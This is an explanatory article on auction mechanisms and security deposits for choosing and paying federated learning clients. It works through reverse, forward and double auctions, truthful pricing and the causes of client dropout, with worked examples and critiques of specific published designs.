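# Auctions and Security Deposits for Selecting Federated Learning Clients

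## How federated learning works and why clients might be paid

Federated learning is a method of training a single machine-learning model on data that never leaves the phones, hospitals or banks that hold it. Each data holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the altered copy, called an update, to a coordinating server. The server merges the updates into one model, sends that model back to the clients, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used it to train the next-word and emoji suggestions in its phone keyboard, and Apple and Meta run their own production systems (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024).

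In federated learning, the server usually owns neither the data nor the machines. Clients use their own electricity and bandwidth, and they can stop before delivering anything. Some researchers therefore propose that the server choose its clients by auction. Some also have the winners put down a security deposit, which they lose if they leave before training ends.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence. The server first selects clients from those that meet its conditions, which for a phone are typically being plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then works through its own examples in small batches, making a small change to the parameters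 after each batch to reduce the model's errors. It may go through all its data several times before it uploads the result. The server averages the results, and the next round starts from that average.

Clients make those repeated local passes to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive on phones. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra passes cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with having clients take one step and report back.

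The average is a weighted one, and a client with more examples counts for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates reach the server in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ trained on, and $n$ is the total across all clients in $S_t$. This algorithm is called Federated Averaging. Daly and colleagues still counted it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

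Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training they send the values 2, 3 and 4 for some parameter. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new value is 3.5. If the largest client drops out before it uploads, the other two get weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the new value is 2.75. The server still gets a model, but one trained on different data. If the missing client was the only one with a certain kind of record, later rounds won't make up for the loss.

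### Phones and organisations

Researchers call training on phones and similar devices "cross-device" and training among organisations "cross-silo". According to *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026), cross-silo training involves two to a hundred clients, each of which should stay throughout training, while a cross-device system may need millions of devices, each with a little data. Even with few clients, current cross-silo projects can train large models or use several supercomputers. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes three US nuclear security laboratories that trained a large language model together, and a second project that spread fine-tuning over four Department of Energy supercomputers.

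Auctions and deposits depend more on whether the server can identify clients than on how many clients there are. In the cross-device setting that Avent and colleagues describe, the server cannot address phones individually, and each phone will probably take part in a task only once. The server can return a deposit only if it can identify the client that paid it, and a reputation score (a record of a client's past reliability or quality) is useful only if the same client returns. Using either on phones therefore requires adding lasting identities, which ordinary federated learning systems on phones do not have.

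For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects, in which the clients are organisations. All 21 reported working under legal contracts that covered access to the model and penalties for violations, and every deployment had one trusted party coordinating it. These arrangements do not resemble a market of strangers, and Kuo and colleagues remark that the incentives in real systems differ fundamentally from those that academic papers study.

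### Why clients drop out

A dropout is a selected client's failure to deliver its update. The most obvious cause is an accident, such as a phone's owner unplugging it or walking out of wi-fi range. Organisations have accidents too, though fewer, and *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) lists communication problems, misconfiguration, power outages and software bugs.

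A client may also leave by choice, because the work turns out to cost more than it pays or somebody else offers more for the same machine. A deposit is meant to discourage such departures.

Dropout can also be sabotage. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an attack, classed as disruption by an insider. But the client that drops out may not be the attacker. Stricker and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker exploited poor network connections to force clients out, and found that removing a valuable client slowed training. Under a deposit scheme, the victim of such an attack might well lose its money.

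The server receives no update whether a client leaves by choice or has a power cut. Unless the server can distinguish the two cases, any rule that penalises clients for leaving by choice will also penalise some that had a power cut.

When a client leaves also matters. Stricker and colleagues ran simulations in which one client out of a small group took part in only two of twenty rounds. A client present for the last two rounds could improve the final model more than one present only early on, because the model loses what it learned from data it no longer trains on. They also found that test scores can hide the damage from a dropout. Clients usually test the model on their own data, so a missing client's records are missing from the test too, and the scores come out too high when data is very uneven across clients. The simulations used small image datasets and at most ten clients, so the size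 of the effects may not carry over to a real consortium. But they suggest that a client that quits near the end can do more harm than one that joins late.

### What taking part costs, and what it brings

The direct costs of taking part are computing time, energy and bandwidth. For an organisation, the larger cost may come before training starts. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described heavy engineering work to set up computers and data pipelines, including agreeing on whether to call a field "address" or "location".

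Clients also risk their privacy, although federated learning is meant to protect it. The updates they send can reveal their data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple bag-of-words text model, where the non-zero entries in an update show exactly which words the user typed. Updates to larger models reveal data less obviously, and Daly and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let the server see only the combined total of many updates. Some risk remains, and a client may reasonably want something in return for taking it.

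In return, a client often gets only the finished model. For a hospital with few scans of a rare disease, a model trained on ten hospitals' scans could be worth far more than the electricity used for training. But the model usually goes to every participant. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, point out that the benefits tend to be late and uncertain, and that all participants share them regardless of what each contributes, so a client does best by contributing little and collecting the model anyway, which economists call free riding. The problem is worse between competitors, since a bank might hesitate to improve a fraud model that a rival will receive on the same terms. One remedy, which Avent and colleagues mention, is to give clients better or worse versions of the model according to what they contributed, and the other obvious one is to pay them.

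Whether clients need to be paid depends on the setting. In the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers have reduced the burden on the owner to almost nothing. Training runs only when the phone is idle and connected to power, and the owner is not supposed to notice it. Many consortia of organisations want to use the model themselves and are bound by contracts. The case for payment looks strongest when the server needs devices or data from strangers who bear a real burden and have no particular use for the model.

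### An auction with five clients

A server that pays its clients needs to know how much to pay. Each client has a true cost, the lowest payment at which it would willingly do the work, and only the client knows that figure. A client that expects to be paid whatever it names will overstate its cost. The server can address this with a reverse auction, in which clients offer their work at a price and the cheapest or best-value offers win.

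In a simple example, a server needs any three of five equally useful clients, whose true costs are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. (Real clients are not equally useful, and published designs mostly score quality along with price.) The server takes the three lowest bids and pays each winner the lowest losing bid. If all five clients bid honestly, that price is 60.

| Client | True cost | Result | Payment | Gain |
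|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | wins | 60 | 40 |
| B | 30 | wins | 60 | 30 |
| C | 50 | wins | 60 | 10 |
| D | 60 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| E | 90 | loses | 0 | 0 |

The server pays the three winners 180 for work that costs them 100. The gain in the last column is payment minus cost. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines a client's utility the same way.

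None of the clients can do better by lying about its costs. If client C asks for 59 instead of 50, it still wins and still gets 60, because D's bid sets the price. If it asks for 65, D takes its place and C loses its gain of 10. Asking for less than 50 changes nothing. Client D can win by bidding 45, but then C becomes the lowest loser, the price falls to 50, and D is paid 50 for work that costs it 60. Client E would also have to bid below 50 to win, and it would lose 40.

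Suppose a client has true cost $c$ and the other four bids are fixed. Let $p$ be the third-lowest of those four. If the client bids below $p$, it is among the three cheapest and is paid $p$. If it bids above $p$, it loses and receives nothing. Its bid doesn't affect $p$, only whether it wins, and winning is worth $p - c$. By bidding exactly $c$, the client wins whenever $p$ exceeds $c$ and loses whenever $p$ is below $c$, which is the best result in both cases. This holds even if the other four clients bid dishonestly, but it assumes the client acts alone.

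A mechanism with this property is called truthful, or "incentive-compatible" in many papers, because no client gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. The auction is also individually rational, meaning that an honest participant does not expect to lose by taking part. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists both among the properties that a good payment scheme should have. The example shows individual rationality in its last column, where no entry is negative, but those figures hold only if the winners finish the job. A client that spends 40 on training and then loses its connection may receive nothing.

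The price of 60 is each winner's critical payment, the highest price it could have asked and still won (if ties go in its favour). In this auction, the auctioneer can read it from the list of bids. If the selection rule is more complicated, the auctioneer can keep everyone else's bid fixed and rerun the selection with the winner's bid higher or lower, narrowing in on the point where that client stops winning. *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) uses this kind of search. It requires a selection rule under which a lower bid never hurts a client's chances. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) derives that condition for buying services, following the economist Roger Myerson.

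The server pays 180 for work that costs 100 so that clients will bid honestly. Some designs instead pay each winner its own bid, as *FMore* (2020) does in an example where three of five devices win a reverse auction. Under that rule, A, B and C would gain by bidding just under 60 if they could guess D's bid, and the server would save almost nothing. If they guessed wrong, one of them might bid too high and lose its place to a more expensive client. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) proves that once the selection rule is fixed and losers receive nothing, critical payments are the only ones that keep the auction truthful.

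### Two meanings of "forward auction"

In most of the literature, a forward auction reverses the roles, so that buyers of training bid for clients. Tang and colleagues use the term this way, for markets in which several servers compete for the same data owners. The servers would then raise their offers for client C, whose true cost is 50, and the highest bidder would win it.

Qammar, Naouri and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain-based Optimized Client Selection and Privacy Preserved Framework for Federated Learning*, use the term differently. In their design, clients bid by offering resources. The server announces the computing power, bandwidth and amount of data it requires, and a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by fixed rules) accepts a new bid only if it offers more than the one before. The server then selects the top bidders. Hewa Kaluannakkage and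 Buyya define the term similarly, with the server as seller and the clients as buyers, and they call the arrangement uncommon because the server is the one that needs clients. Without qualification, the term means buyers bidding for clients.

An auction settles which clients should do the work and at what price, but a winner can still quit partway through if it finds a better option. Qammar and colleagues therefore also collect a security deposit, so a client that quits loses both the deposit and the payment.

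## The case for reverse auctions, in which clients name their price

A server could offer its clients a fixed price instead of running an auction, but it would have trouble choosing the price. In the earlier example, five clients have true costs of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, and the server needs three of them. If the server offers 40, only two clients accept. If it offers 95, all five accept, and it pays 285 for the three it takes. Those three may include D and E, whose combined cost is 150, instead of A and B. An offer of 50 would attract only the three clients with the lowest costs, for a total of 150, which is less than the 180 the server pays in the auction. But the server would need to know each client's cost to choose that price.

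Supporters of reverse auctions argue that servers seldom know this. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) models each client's cost as depending on its private characteristics and on the data, computing power and bandwidth it contributes. *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning* (Wang and Yen) gives the example of a battery-powered sensor and a well-powered workstation, which would respond very differently to the same offer. Costs also change over time. In *FMore*'s worked example, a device improves its offer from one round to the next, perhaps because it has more to spare. A server that reruns the auction learns of such changes from the new bids. With a fixed price, it has to notice that too few clients are accepting and then guess a new price.

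The argument is weaker if clients' costs are similar, or if the server has hired similar clients often enough to learn the going rate. The cheapest clients are also not always the best choice. Zeng and colleagues point out that a few good participants can improve a model more than many slow ones with poor data. Most auctions for federated learning therefore weigh the price against what the client offers.

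### Bids that include a schedule

Many early designs assumed that the winners train from the first round to the last. In 2021, Zhou, Pang and colleagues, in *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning*, proposed an auction for clients that can take part only some of the time. Each bid contains:

- a price for the whole job;
- a window of rounds during which the client is available;
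- the number of rounds within that window that the client will join, which its battery may limit;
- a "local accuracy", which describes how thoroughly the client will train in each round.

A client can submit several bids with different windows, but the server accepts at most one of them.

Despite its name, a lower local accuracy is better. It is the fraction of the gradient that remains after the client has trained. (The gradient measures how steeply the model's error changes as its parameters change, and it shrinks towards zero as training finishes.) A client that promises 0.3 does more work in each round than one that promises 0.8. The number of rounds needed depends on the least thorough winner:

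$$T_g = \frac{C}{1-\theta_{\max}}$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the highest, and therefore worst, local accuracy among the winners, and $C$ depends on how good the finished model must be. Training takes $2C$ rounds if the worst winner promises 0.5, and $5C$ if it promises 0.8. A single winner with a high value therefore makes training longer for everybody, and the server can't tell how many rounds it must fill until it has chosen the clients.

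The aim is to have at least $K$ clients in every round at the lowest social cost, which is the total of the winners' true costs. The server pays more than this total because it also covers the winners' gains. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to find the cheapest combination quickly when there are many clients, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it.

The server tries each number of rounds up to some maximum. For each number, it discards bids whose local accuracy is too poor for training to finish in time, and bids from clients too slow to meet the time limit for a single round. It then picks winners from the remaining bids. After trying every number, it keeps the cheapest result.

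For each number of rounds, the server picks winners one at a time. For each bid, it finds the rounds in the client's window that have the fewest clients so far, counts the vacancies the client would fill, and divides the price by that count. It picks the client with the lowest price per vacancy, then recalculates because some vacancies have been filled, and repeats until every round is full.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with three rounds that need one client each.

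| Client | Price | Available in | Rounds it will join | Cost per vacancy, first choice | Cost per vacancy, second choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | rounds 1–2 | 1 | $2.00 | already chosen | $2.50 |
| 2 | $6 | rounds 2–3 | 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 | loses |
| 3 | $5 | rounds 1–3 | 2 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $6.00 |

Client 1 has the lowest cost per vacancy, so it wins and takes round 1. Client 3 then beats client 2 for rounds 2 and 3. The server pays each winner the runner-up's cost per vacancy, multiplied by the number of vacancies the winner fills. Client 1 gets $2.50 for one vacancy, and client 3 gets $6 for two vacancies at $3 each. In total, the server pays $8.50 for work that costs $7.

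The payments in this example are critical payments, because client 1 would lose if it asked for more than $2.50 and client 3 would lose if it asked for more than $6. Zhou and colleagues say the auction's payments are always critical, and their proof that the auction is truthful depends on this. However, they only consider the step at which a client wins, and a client that isn't chosen at one step may still win at a later one.

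Suppose training lasts two rounds, with one client in each. Clients A and C can only do round 1, at true costs of 1 and 10, and clients B and D can only do round 2, at true costs of 2 and 12. If everybody is honest, A wins first and is paid 2, the price asked by the runner-up, B. If A asks for 5 instead, B wins first and fills round 2, so A has only C to beat and is paid 10. A gains by exaggerating its cost, so the auction as published is not always truthful. For a given number of rounds, the server could fix this by paying A the highest price at which it would win at any step, which is 10 here, but the server would then pay more.

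### How well the scheduling auction performed

Zhou and colleagues tested their auction only in simulation, and they measured costs and running time, not the quality of a trained model. The default setup had 1,000 clients with five bids each, at most 50 rounds, and 20 clients needed per round. They set prices randomly between 10 and 50 and local accuracies randomly between 0.3 and 0.8.

The method for picking winners kept the social cost within 1.3 times the optimum. The full auction also beat three simpler methods:

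- Its social cost was 10% lower than that of a greedy method that divides each price by the number of rounds offered.
- It was 40% lower than that of an online auction first designed for cloud computing.
- It was 75% lower than that of a first-come, first-served rule.

The 10% figure is the most informative, because that greedy method also looks for cheap rounds and differs mainly in ignoring whether other clients have already filled them. The first-come, first-served rule is easy to beat because it ignores price. The simulation made it even easier to beat, because prices were unrelated to the amount of work. A client that offered ten rounds was as likely to ask for 15 as a client that offered one. In a real market, longer jobs would usually cost more, so choosing by cost per round would probably save less.

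The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated result. Zhou and colleagues prove that the social cost stays within a certain multiple of the optimum, which grows with the number of rounds and the spread of prices. At 26 rounds, where simulated costs were lowest, the part of the multiple that depends on rounds is already about 3.9, before accounting for prices. The figure of 1.3 comes from these simulated markets and may not hold in others.

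Speed seems less of a worry. The auction finished within 60 seconds on a laptop with 9,000 clients and ten bids each.

### Declaring absences in advance

The availability window addresses one cause of dropouts, absences a client can predict. If a phone's owner charges it every night, the phone can bid for nighttime rounds, and the server will find other clients for the daytime. Without a window, the phone would have to stay out of the auction or win a place in rounds it would miss.

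The server accepts only one of each client's bids, so a client that will be away for rounds 10 to 20 can bid for the rounds before the gap and for the rounds after it, but can't win both. Zhou and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that a client's battery will last for only one period. The rule may suit a phone, but it would waste much of what a hospital with a week of planned maintenance could offer.

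Clients might also lie about their windows. If a client claims to be free for longer than it is, the server may assign it a round that it misses, and Zhou and colleagues say the server would refuse to pay. If it claims to be free for less time than it is, the server has fewer vacancies to offer it, so its cost per vacancy may rise, and it becomes less likely to win.

A window doesn't help when a client drops out unexpectedly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that clients on unstable connections will often drop out, and leave the problem to future work. Their method provides no spare clients, since the server stops hiring once each round has 20. The server could ask for 22 when it needs 20, but it would have to pay for the extra two whether or not anybody dropped out.

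### Scoring quality along with price

*FMore* is a design for devices that differ in several ways at once, such as how much data they hold and how fast their connections are. The server announces a scoring formula before the bidding:

$$S = s(q_1, \dots, q_m) - p$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the amounts of each resource a device offers, $s$ is the formula that turns them into a single value, and $p$ is the device's asking price. The $K$ devices with the highest scores win, and each receives its asking price.

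The server can choose $s$ to suit the task. It can add resources together if one can substitute for another, or count only the scarcer one if a device needs both. The paper's example uses the second method with data and bandwidth. A device that bids 0.10, the lowest price, loses because its connection is slow, while one that bids 0.20 wins because it has plenty of both.

*FMore* gives formulas for how far above its true cost a device should bid under this payment rule, assuming that every device knows how costs are spread among its rivals and bids accordingly. In the simplest case there is one winner, all devices offer the same quality, and true costs are evenly spread between 0 and 100. A device with true cost $c$ and $N-1$ rivals should then ask for

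$$c + \frac{100-c}{N}$$

A client whose true cost is 50 asks for 75 against one rival and 55 against nine. Competition lowers the price even though no client bids its true cost.

The formula for several winners is wrong because it leaves out the number of ways rivals can rank above a device. For example, with three devices and three places, every device is certain to win, but the formula gives a middling device a 75% chance.

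*FMore* also proves incentive compatibility, but in a narrower sense than the term has for a truthful auction. The proof shows that a device gains nothing by declaring less of a resource than it has. It does not cover devices that declare more than they have, which *FMore* assumes will not happen.

The tests of *FMore* did involve training models. In simulations with 100 devices, of which 20 won each round, the auction needed 51.3% fewer rounds on average than random selection, and accuracy was 28% higher. On a real cluster of 31 machines and a server, the auction took 8 rounds and 428 seconds to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Random selection took almost 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds.

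Those are large gains, but they come from choosing devices with more data and better hardware. If the server could see each device's data and hardware, it could have made much the same choice without an auction. The experiments therefore support scoring clients on quality more than asking them for prices.

Always choosing the highest-scoring devices can also harm the model when each device has little data, because the model may overfit the data of the few that keep winning and do badly on everyone else's. To avoid this, a variant of *FMore* has the server go down the ranking and accept each device with some probability. The variant did better than the original when devices had little data, but training slowed as selection became more random.

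### Valuing data and learning the rule

Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*, tried to estimate what a client's data is worth. They used two clients to train a network to recognise handwritten digits, varied how much data the clients had and how uneven their mix of digits was, and fitted a curve to the resulting accuracy. More data raises accuracy, but each extra batch raises it by less, so a client is worth more to a server that has hired nobody than to one that already has plenty of data.

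Their clients also share wireless channels, and two clients that ask for the same channel can't both win. The server sorts the clients into bands by how much their data differs from the overall population, then goes through the bands in random order. Within a band, it repeatedly picks the client that adds the most value after costs, with a penalty for clients whose channels clash with many others. It moves on to the next band when the next client would cost more than the value it adds.

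To set a winner's payment, the server reruns the selection in that band without the winner, then finds the highest price at which the winner could have been selected at any step. Zhou and colleagues' rule lacks this search. Jiao and colleagues prove that the auction is truthful, individually rational and runs in a reasonable time, assuming that clients never overstate their data.

Going through the bands in random order wastes some value, so Jiao and colleagues built a second version in which a neural network scores the clients. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was social welfare, the value of the data minus everybody's costs.

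A network trained this way could easily ruin the incentive to bid truthfully, for example by giving a client a better score for asking a higher price. Jiao and colleagues prevent this by building the network so that a lower price or more data always raises the score. Winners again receive their critical payments, and they argue that the learned auction is truthful for the same reasons as the first auction.

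They compared the two auctions on 1,000 simulated markets, with 50 clients in each by default. The learned auction produced more social welfare, although it shared the work less evenly. Both did better than an auction for wireless channels that considered only price. They trained no models for these comparisons and took the value of the data from the fitted curve. They had fitted that curve to one simple task with two clients, so it may not reflect the value of data in larger or harder tasks.

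### Clients that turn up during training

In all of these auctions, the server must have all the bids before it chooses clients. Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022), in *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint*, let clients arrive during training. The server has a fixed budget and can hire more clients before each round. It does not know who will arrive later, and whatever it spends now reduces what it can offer them.

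The server ranks clients by their price per round divided by their reputation score, which is an input to the auction. Before the first round, it spends part of the budget (35% in the experiments) on the clients with the lowest ratios. From then on, it randomly divides all the clients that have arrived into two groups. It uses each group's bids to calculate the most it can afford to pay per unit of reputation, and applies that limit to the other group. A client's own bid therefore doesn't affect the limit it has to meet.

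Suppose a client with a reputation of 0.6 asks for 0.3 a round, which is 0.5 per unit of reputation. If the other group's bids set a limit of 0.6 per unit, the server selects the client. With six rounds left, the client receives 6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 2.16, instead of the 1.80 it asked for. If the limit rises in a later round, the server raises the client's pay for the remaining rounds, so the client has no reason to wait for a better offer.

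Those increases come out of the budget, and the proofs that clients will be honest about their costs and arrival times hold only while enough of it is left. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the server never overspends, that no winner receives less than its bid, that the calculation is fast, and that any client can win if it bids low enough while money remains. The last property matters because some older online auctions reject everyone who arrives early and use their bids only to set a price, which gives clients a reason to arrive late.

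Zhang and colleagues tested the auction in simulations that included training small models. Half of the 30 clients had correctly labelled data, and the rest had wrong labels mixed in. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 94% of the clients hired through the auction had correct labels, compared with 48% under random selection.

They also tried a fixed price of 0.75 per unit of reputation, which directly tests the argument for auctions. The fixed price was nearly as good at finding clients with correct labels, at 92%. But the finished models were worse, with an average loss (a measure of error) of 1.50 compared with 1.12 for the auction, probably because the price was too high. Clients with correct labels asked for between 0.4 and 0.6 a round, so if their reputations were close to 1, the server overpaid them and could afford fewer. A lower fixed price might have closed much of the gap,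 but the server would have needed to know the clients' costs to set it.

Clients can join this auction late, but Zhang and colleagues assume that every client stays until the end once it has bid. In principle, a server could replace dropouts with late arrivals, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Several buyers with separate budgets

A client may have more than one server to work for. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents two auctions for several buyers, each with a budget and a model to train. Some clients don't work well together, perhaps because they share a wireless channel or their data comes from the same source, so the auctions limit how many clients each buyer can take from any such group.

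In the first auction, the buyers pool their money. The server ranks the clients by price divided by reputation and goes down the list. At each client, it finds the set of clients so far with the greatest total reputation that the group limits allow. It stops just before the cost of hiring that set at the current ratio would exceed the pooled budget. The server pays every winner the same amount per unit of reputation, which is the lower of the next client's ratio and the budget divided by the total reputation hired.

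If the buyers keep their budgets separate, a client might misstate its cost to get a richer buyer. In the second auction, the server therefore sorts clients into sets with similar reputations and treats all clients in a set as equally good. For each set, it looks for the lowest price at which the buyers can fill all the places they can afford. It then fills those places, favoring low bids, and caps every payment at that price. A winner receives less than the cap if a bid below the cap would already have been too high to win. Finally, the server picks one set at random and hires only from that set.

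Liu and colleagues prove that both auctions are truthful, individually rational and within budget. They also prove limits on how far the total reputation hired can fall below the best possible. For pooled budgets, if the best client's reputation is twice the worst client's, the auction always gets at least a quarter of the best possible total. The guarantee for separate budgets is very loose. With five buyers and the settings in the experiments, it can allow an average result as low as 1/110 of the best.

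In simulations with 120 clients, the auctions did far better than those limits suggest. Liu and colleagues compared the new auction with an older one designed for a single buyer, which they adapted by assigning its winners to buyers at random. When two buyers pooled their budgets to train on Fashion-MNIST, average accuracy was 79.7% with the new auction and 79.6% with the older one. With twelve buyers pooling their budgets, it was 78.9% and 56.0%. The larger gap is unsurprising, but it does suggest that a server with several buyers can't simply reuse a single-buyer auction.

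Pooling the buyers' budgets raised average accuracy only slightly, from 51.4% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 with twelve buyers. Buyers that prefer to keep their budgets separate may therefore lose little by doing so.

### Privacy as part of the price

In the auctions described so far, clients' costs come mostly from computing, communication and data. A client's price can also cover the privacy risk of taking part, which some clients will mind more than others. Wang and Yen describe earlier work by Kim that included privacy levels in the costs of small connected devices. *Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism with Personalized Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines an auction with privacy protection that varies from client to client.

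The basic argument for auctions applies well to privacy, because a server can estimate what electricity costs but has little idea how much a client values its privacy. Privacy also makes quality harder to score, because clients commonly protect themselves by adding random noise to their updates, which makes the updates less useful to the server. A client that wants more protection may therefore charge more for a less useful update.

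### Double auctions

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both submit bids. Wang and Yen propose one for markets in which each client can work for several servers at once. They give the example of research institutions that each train a diagnostic model on data from the same group of medical providers. If each provider could work for only one institution, much of its data and computing power would go unused.

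In each round, the servers state how much training data and processor speed they want from each client, and the clients state how much they will supply. Bidding continues until the two sides agree on an allocation. A server benefits from accuracy and short training times, while a client has to account for the energy it uses. Wang and Yen note that an earlier double auction by Mai and colleagues left out training time, so it could give slow clients too much work and delay everyone.

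Wang and Yen prove that the bidding converges to the allocation with the greatest social welfare, that no participant loses by taking part, that the payments balance, and that the auction is incentive-compatible. In general, a mechanism can't have all of these properties if participants bid strategically. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even one buyer and one seller with private values can't always reach the efficient trade without an outside subsidy. The result therefore presumably assumes that participants respond to prices without trying to influence them, which is more plausible for one phone among thousands than for one hospital among five.

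The auction takes place once, before training begins, and the allocation stays the same throughout. Wang and Yen considered repeating the auction before every training round, but found that their accuracy formula describes only the finished model and that changing the allocation midway could disrupt training. If a client drops out, every model it was helping to train loses its data, and the servers cannot hold another auction to replace the client.

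## The case for forward auctions, in which buyers bid for clients

Most reverse auctions for federated learning have a single buyer, and clients compete to be selected. Tang and Yu (2023), in *Utility-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers in Auction-based Federated Learning*, call this unrealistic for an open marketplace, where several buyers would train models at once and try to recruit the same clients. They propose a forward auction instead.

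The case for forward auctions is stronger when a client is worth far more to one buyer than to another and only the buyers know how much. In a reverse auction, clients reveal their costs, but buyers don't reveal what a particular client is worth to them, so the client may go to a buyer that values it less. Having several buyers isn't enough to justify a forward auction, since Liu and colleagues serve up to twelve buyers with reverse auctions.

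The idea is older than Tang and Yu's paper. The survey by Tang and colleagues describes a 2020 design by Lim and colleagues in which several buyers bid for one client's resources.

### How a client is sold

*Multi-Session Budget Optimization for Forward Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2023) describes the steps of a forward auction. A client with data to offer sends the auctioneer a description of the data and a reserve price, the lowest payment it will accept. The auctioneer passes these to the buyers, who each decide whether to bid and how much. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Once a buyer has spent its budget or no clients remain, the buyer trains its model with the clients it has won.

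Suppose client C from the earlier example sets its reserve price at its true cost of 50, and three buyers bid 80, 70 and 40. The first buyer wins and pays 70, so C gains 20. If the second buyer doesn't bid, the price falls to 40, below the reserve, so the auctioneer cancels the sale even though the first buyer bid 80. Under the usual rule for second-price auctions, that buyer would pay 50, and both sides would be at least as well off as with no sale.

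When only one client is for sale, a buyer should bid what the client is worth to it, for the same reason that clients in the reverse auction should bid their true costs. But a buyer that does this for every client may spend its whole budget on the first few. Most research on forward auctions is about how to avoid that.

### Setting a bid

Tang and Yu's first method, Fed-Bidder, starts by estimating the client's value:

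$$s = \ln(1 + \theta^{T} q)$$

Here $q$ lists the client's features, such as its identity and how much data it has, and $\theta$ lists their weights. Because of the logarithm, each extra batch of data adds less value than the last. After training with the clients it has won, the buyer compares their actual contributions with its estimates and adjusts the weights.

The buyer also needs to know how likely a bid is to win. In the simpler version of Fed-Bidder, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/(c+b)$, so a bid of $c$ has an even chance. The best bid is then

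$$b = \sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s\,c}{1+\lambda}} - c$$

where $\lambda$ is zero if the buyer has money to spare and rises as its budget gets tighter. If $c$ is 10 and money is plentiful, the buyer should bid 10 for a client worth 30 and 20 for a client worth 80. If $\lambda$ rises to 1, the bid for the second client falls to about 12.4, and its chance of winning drops from 67% to 55%.

This derivation assumes that winners pay their full bids. In a second-price auction they usually pay less, and the best bid would be $s/(1+\lambda)$, which is proportional to the client's value. The square-root formula is therefore wrong for the second-price auctions in which Tang and Yu later tested Fed-Bidder. Tang and Yu also based the curve for the chance of winning on data from online advertising, which may not resemble a market for federated learning clients.

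In the original tests, six buyers with different strategies competed for 100 clients, half of which had blurred images. Fed-Bidder won 12.11% more data than the best rival, paid 21.87% less per thousand examples, and produced models that were 1.57% more accurate. That rival set its bids in proportion to value, which is the right form for a second-price auction, so its result probably depended on how well its ratio of bid to value suited the budget.

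### Spreading a budget over several sessions

A buyer may retrain its model whenever its clients have new data, recruiting clients each time. MultiBOS-AFL, the method in Tang and Yu's multi-session paper, uses two programs trained by reinforcement learning. The first sets how much of the budget to spend in the next session, based on the clients available and the results of earlier sessions. The second sets the bid for each client, based on its reputation, the number of clients still to come and the money left for that session.

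The first program is meant to hire clients with the greatest total reputation, but the reward it learns from is the average reputation of those it hires. It would earn a higher reward for hiring one excellent client than for hiring that client and ten good ones.

In simulations with nine buyers, MultiBOS-AFL obtained 12.28% more total reputation and 14.52% more data than the best rival, although accuracy rose by only 1.23%. Every buyer bid in a forward auction, so the results show that a buyer gains by bidding better than its rivals, but not whether buyers or clients would have done better in a reverse auction.

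### MARL-AFL and its floor on bids

If every buyer bids only for itself, the strongest buyers may take most of the good clients. *Competitive-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2023) proposes MARL-AFL to make the outcome fairer. Each buyer has a bidding agent, a neural network that sets bids using the buyer's remaining budget, the value of the client on offer and the number of auctions left. The highest bidder again wins and pays the second-highest bid.

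During training, however, the agents share the reward for the client's value. Agent $i$ receives the fraction

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\tau}}$$

where $b_i$ is its bid and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. In the experiments $\tau$ was 4, at which bids of 8, 4 and 0 earn 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. A lower temperature gives nearly everything to the highest bidder, and a higher one makes the shares more equal. This changes only what the agents learn from, since the winning buyer still gets the client.

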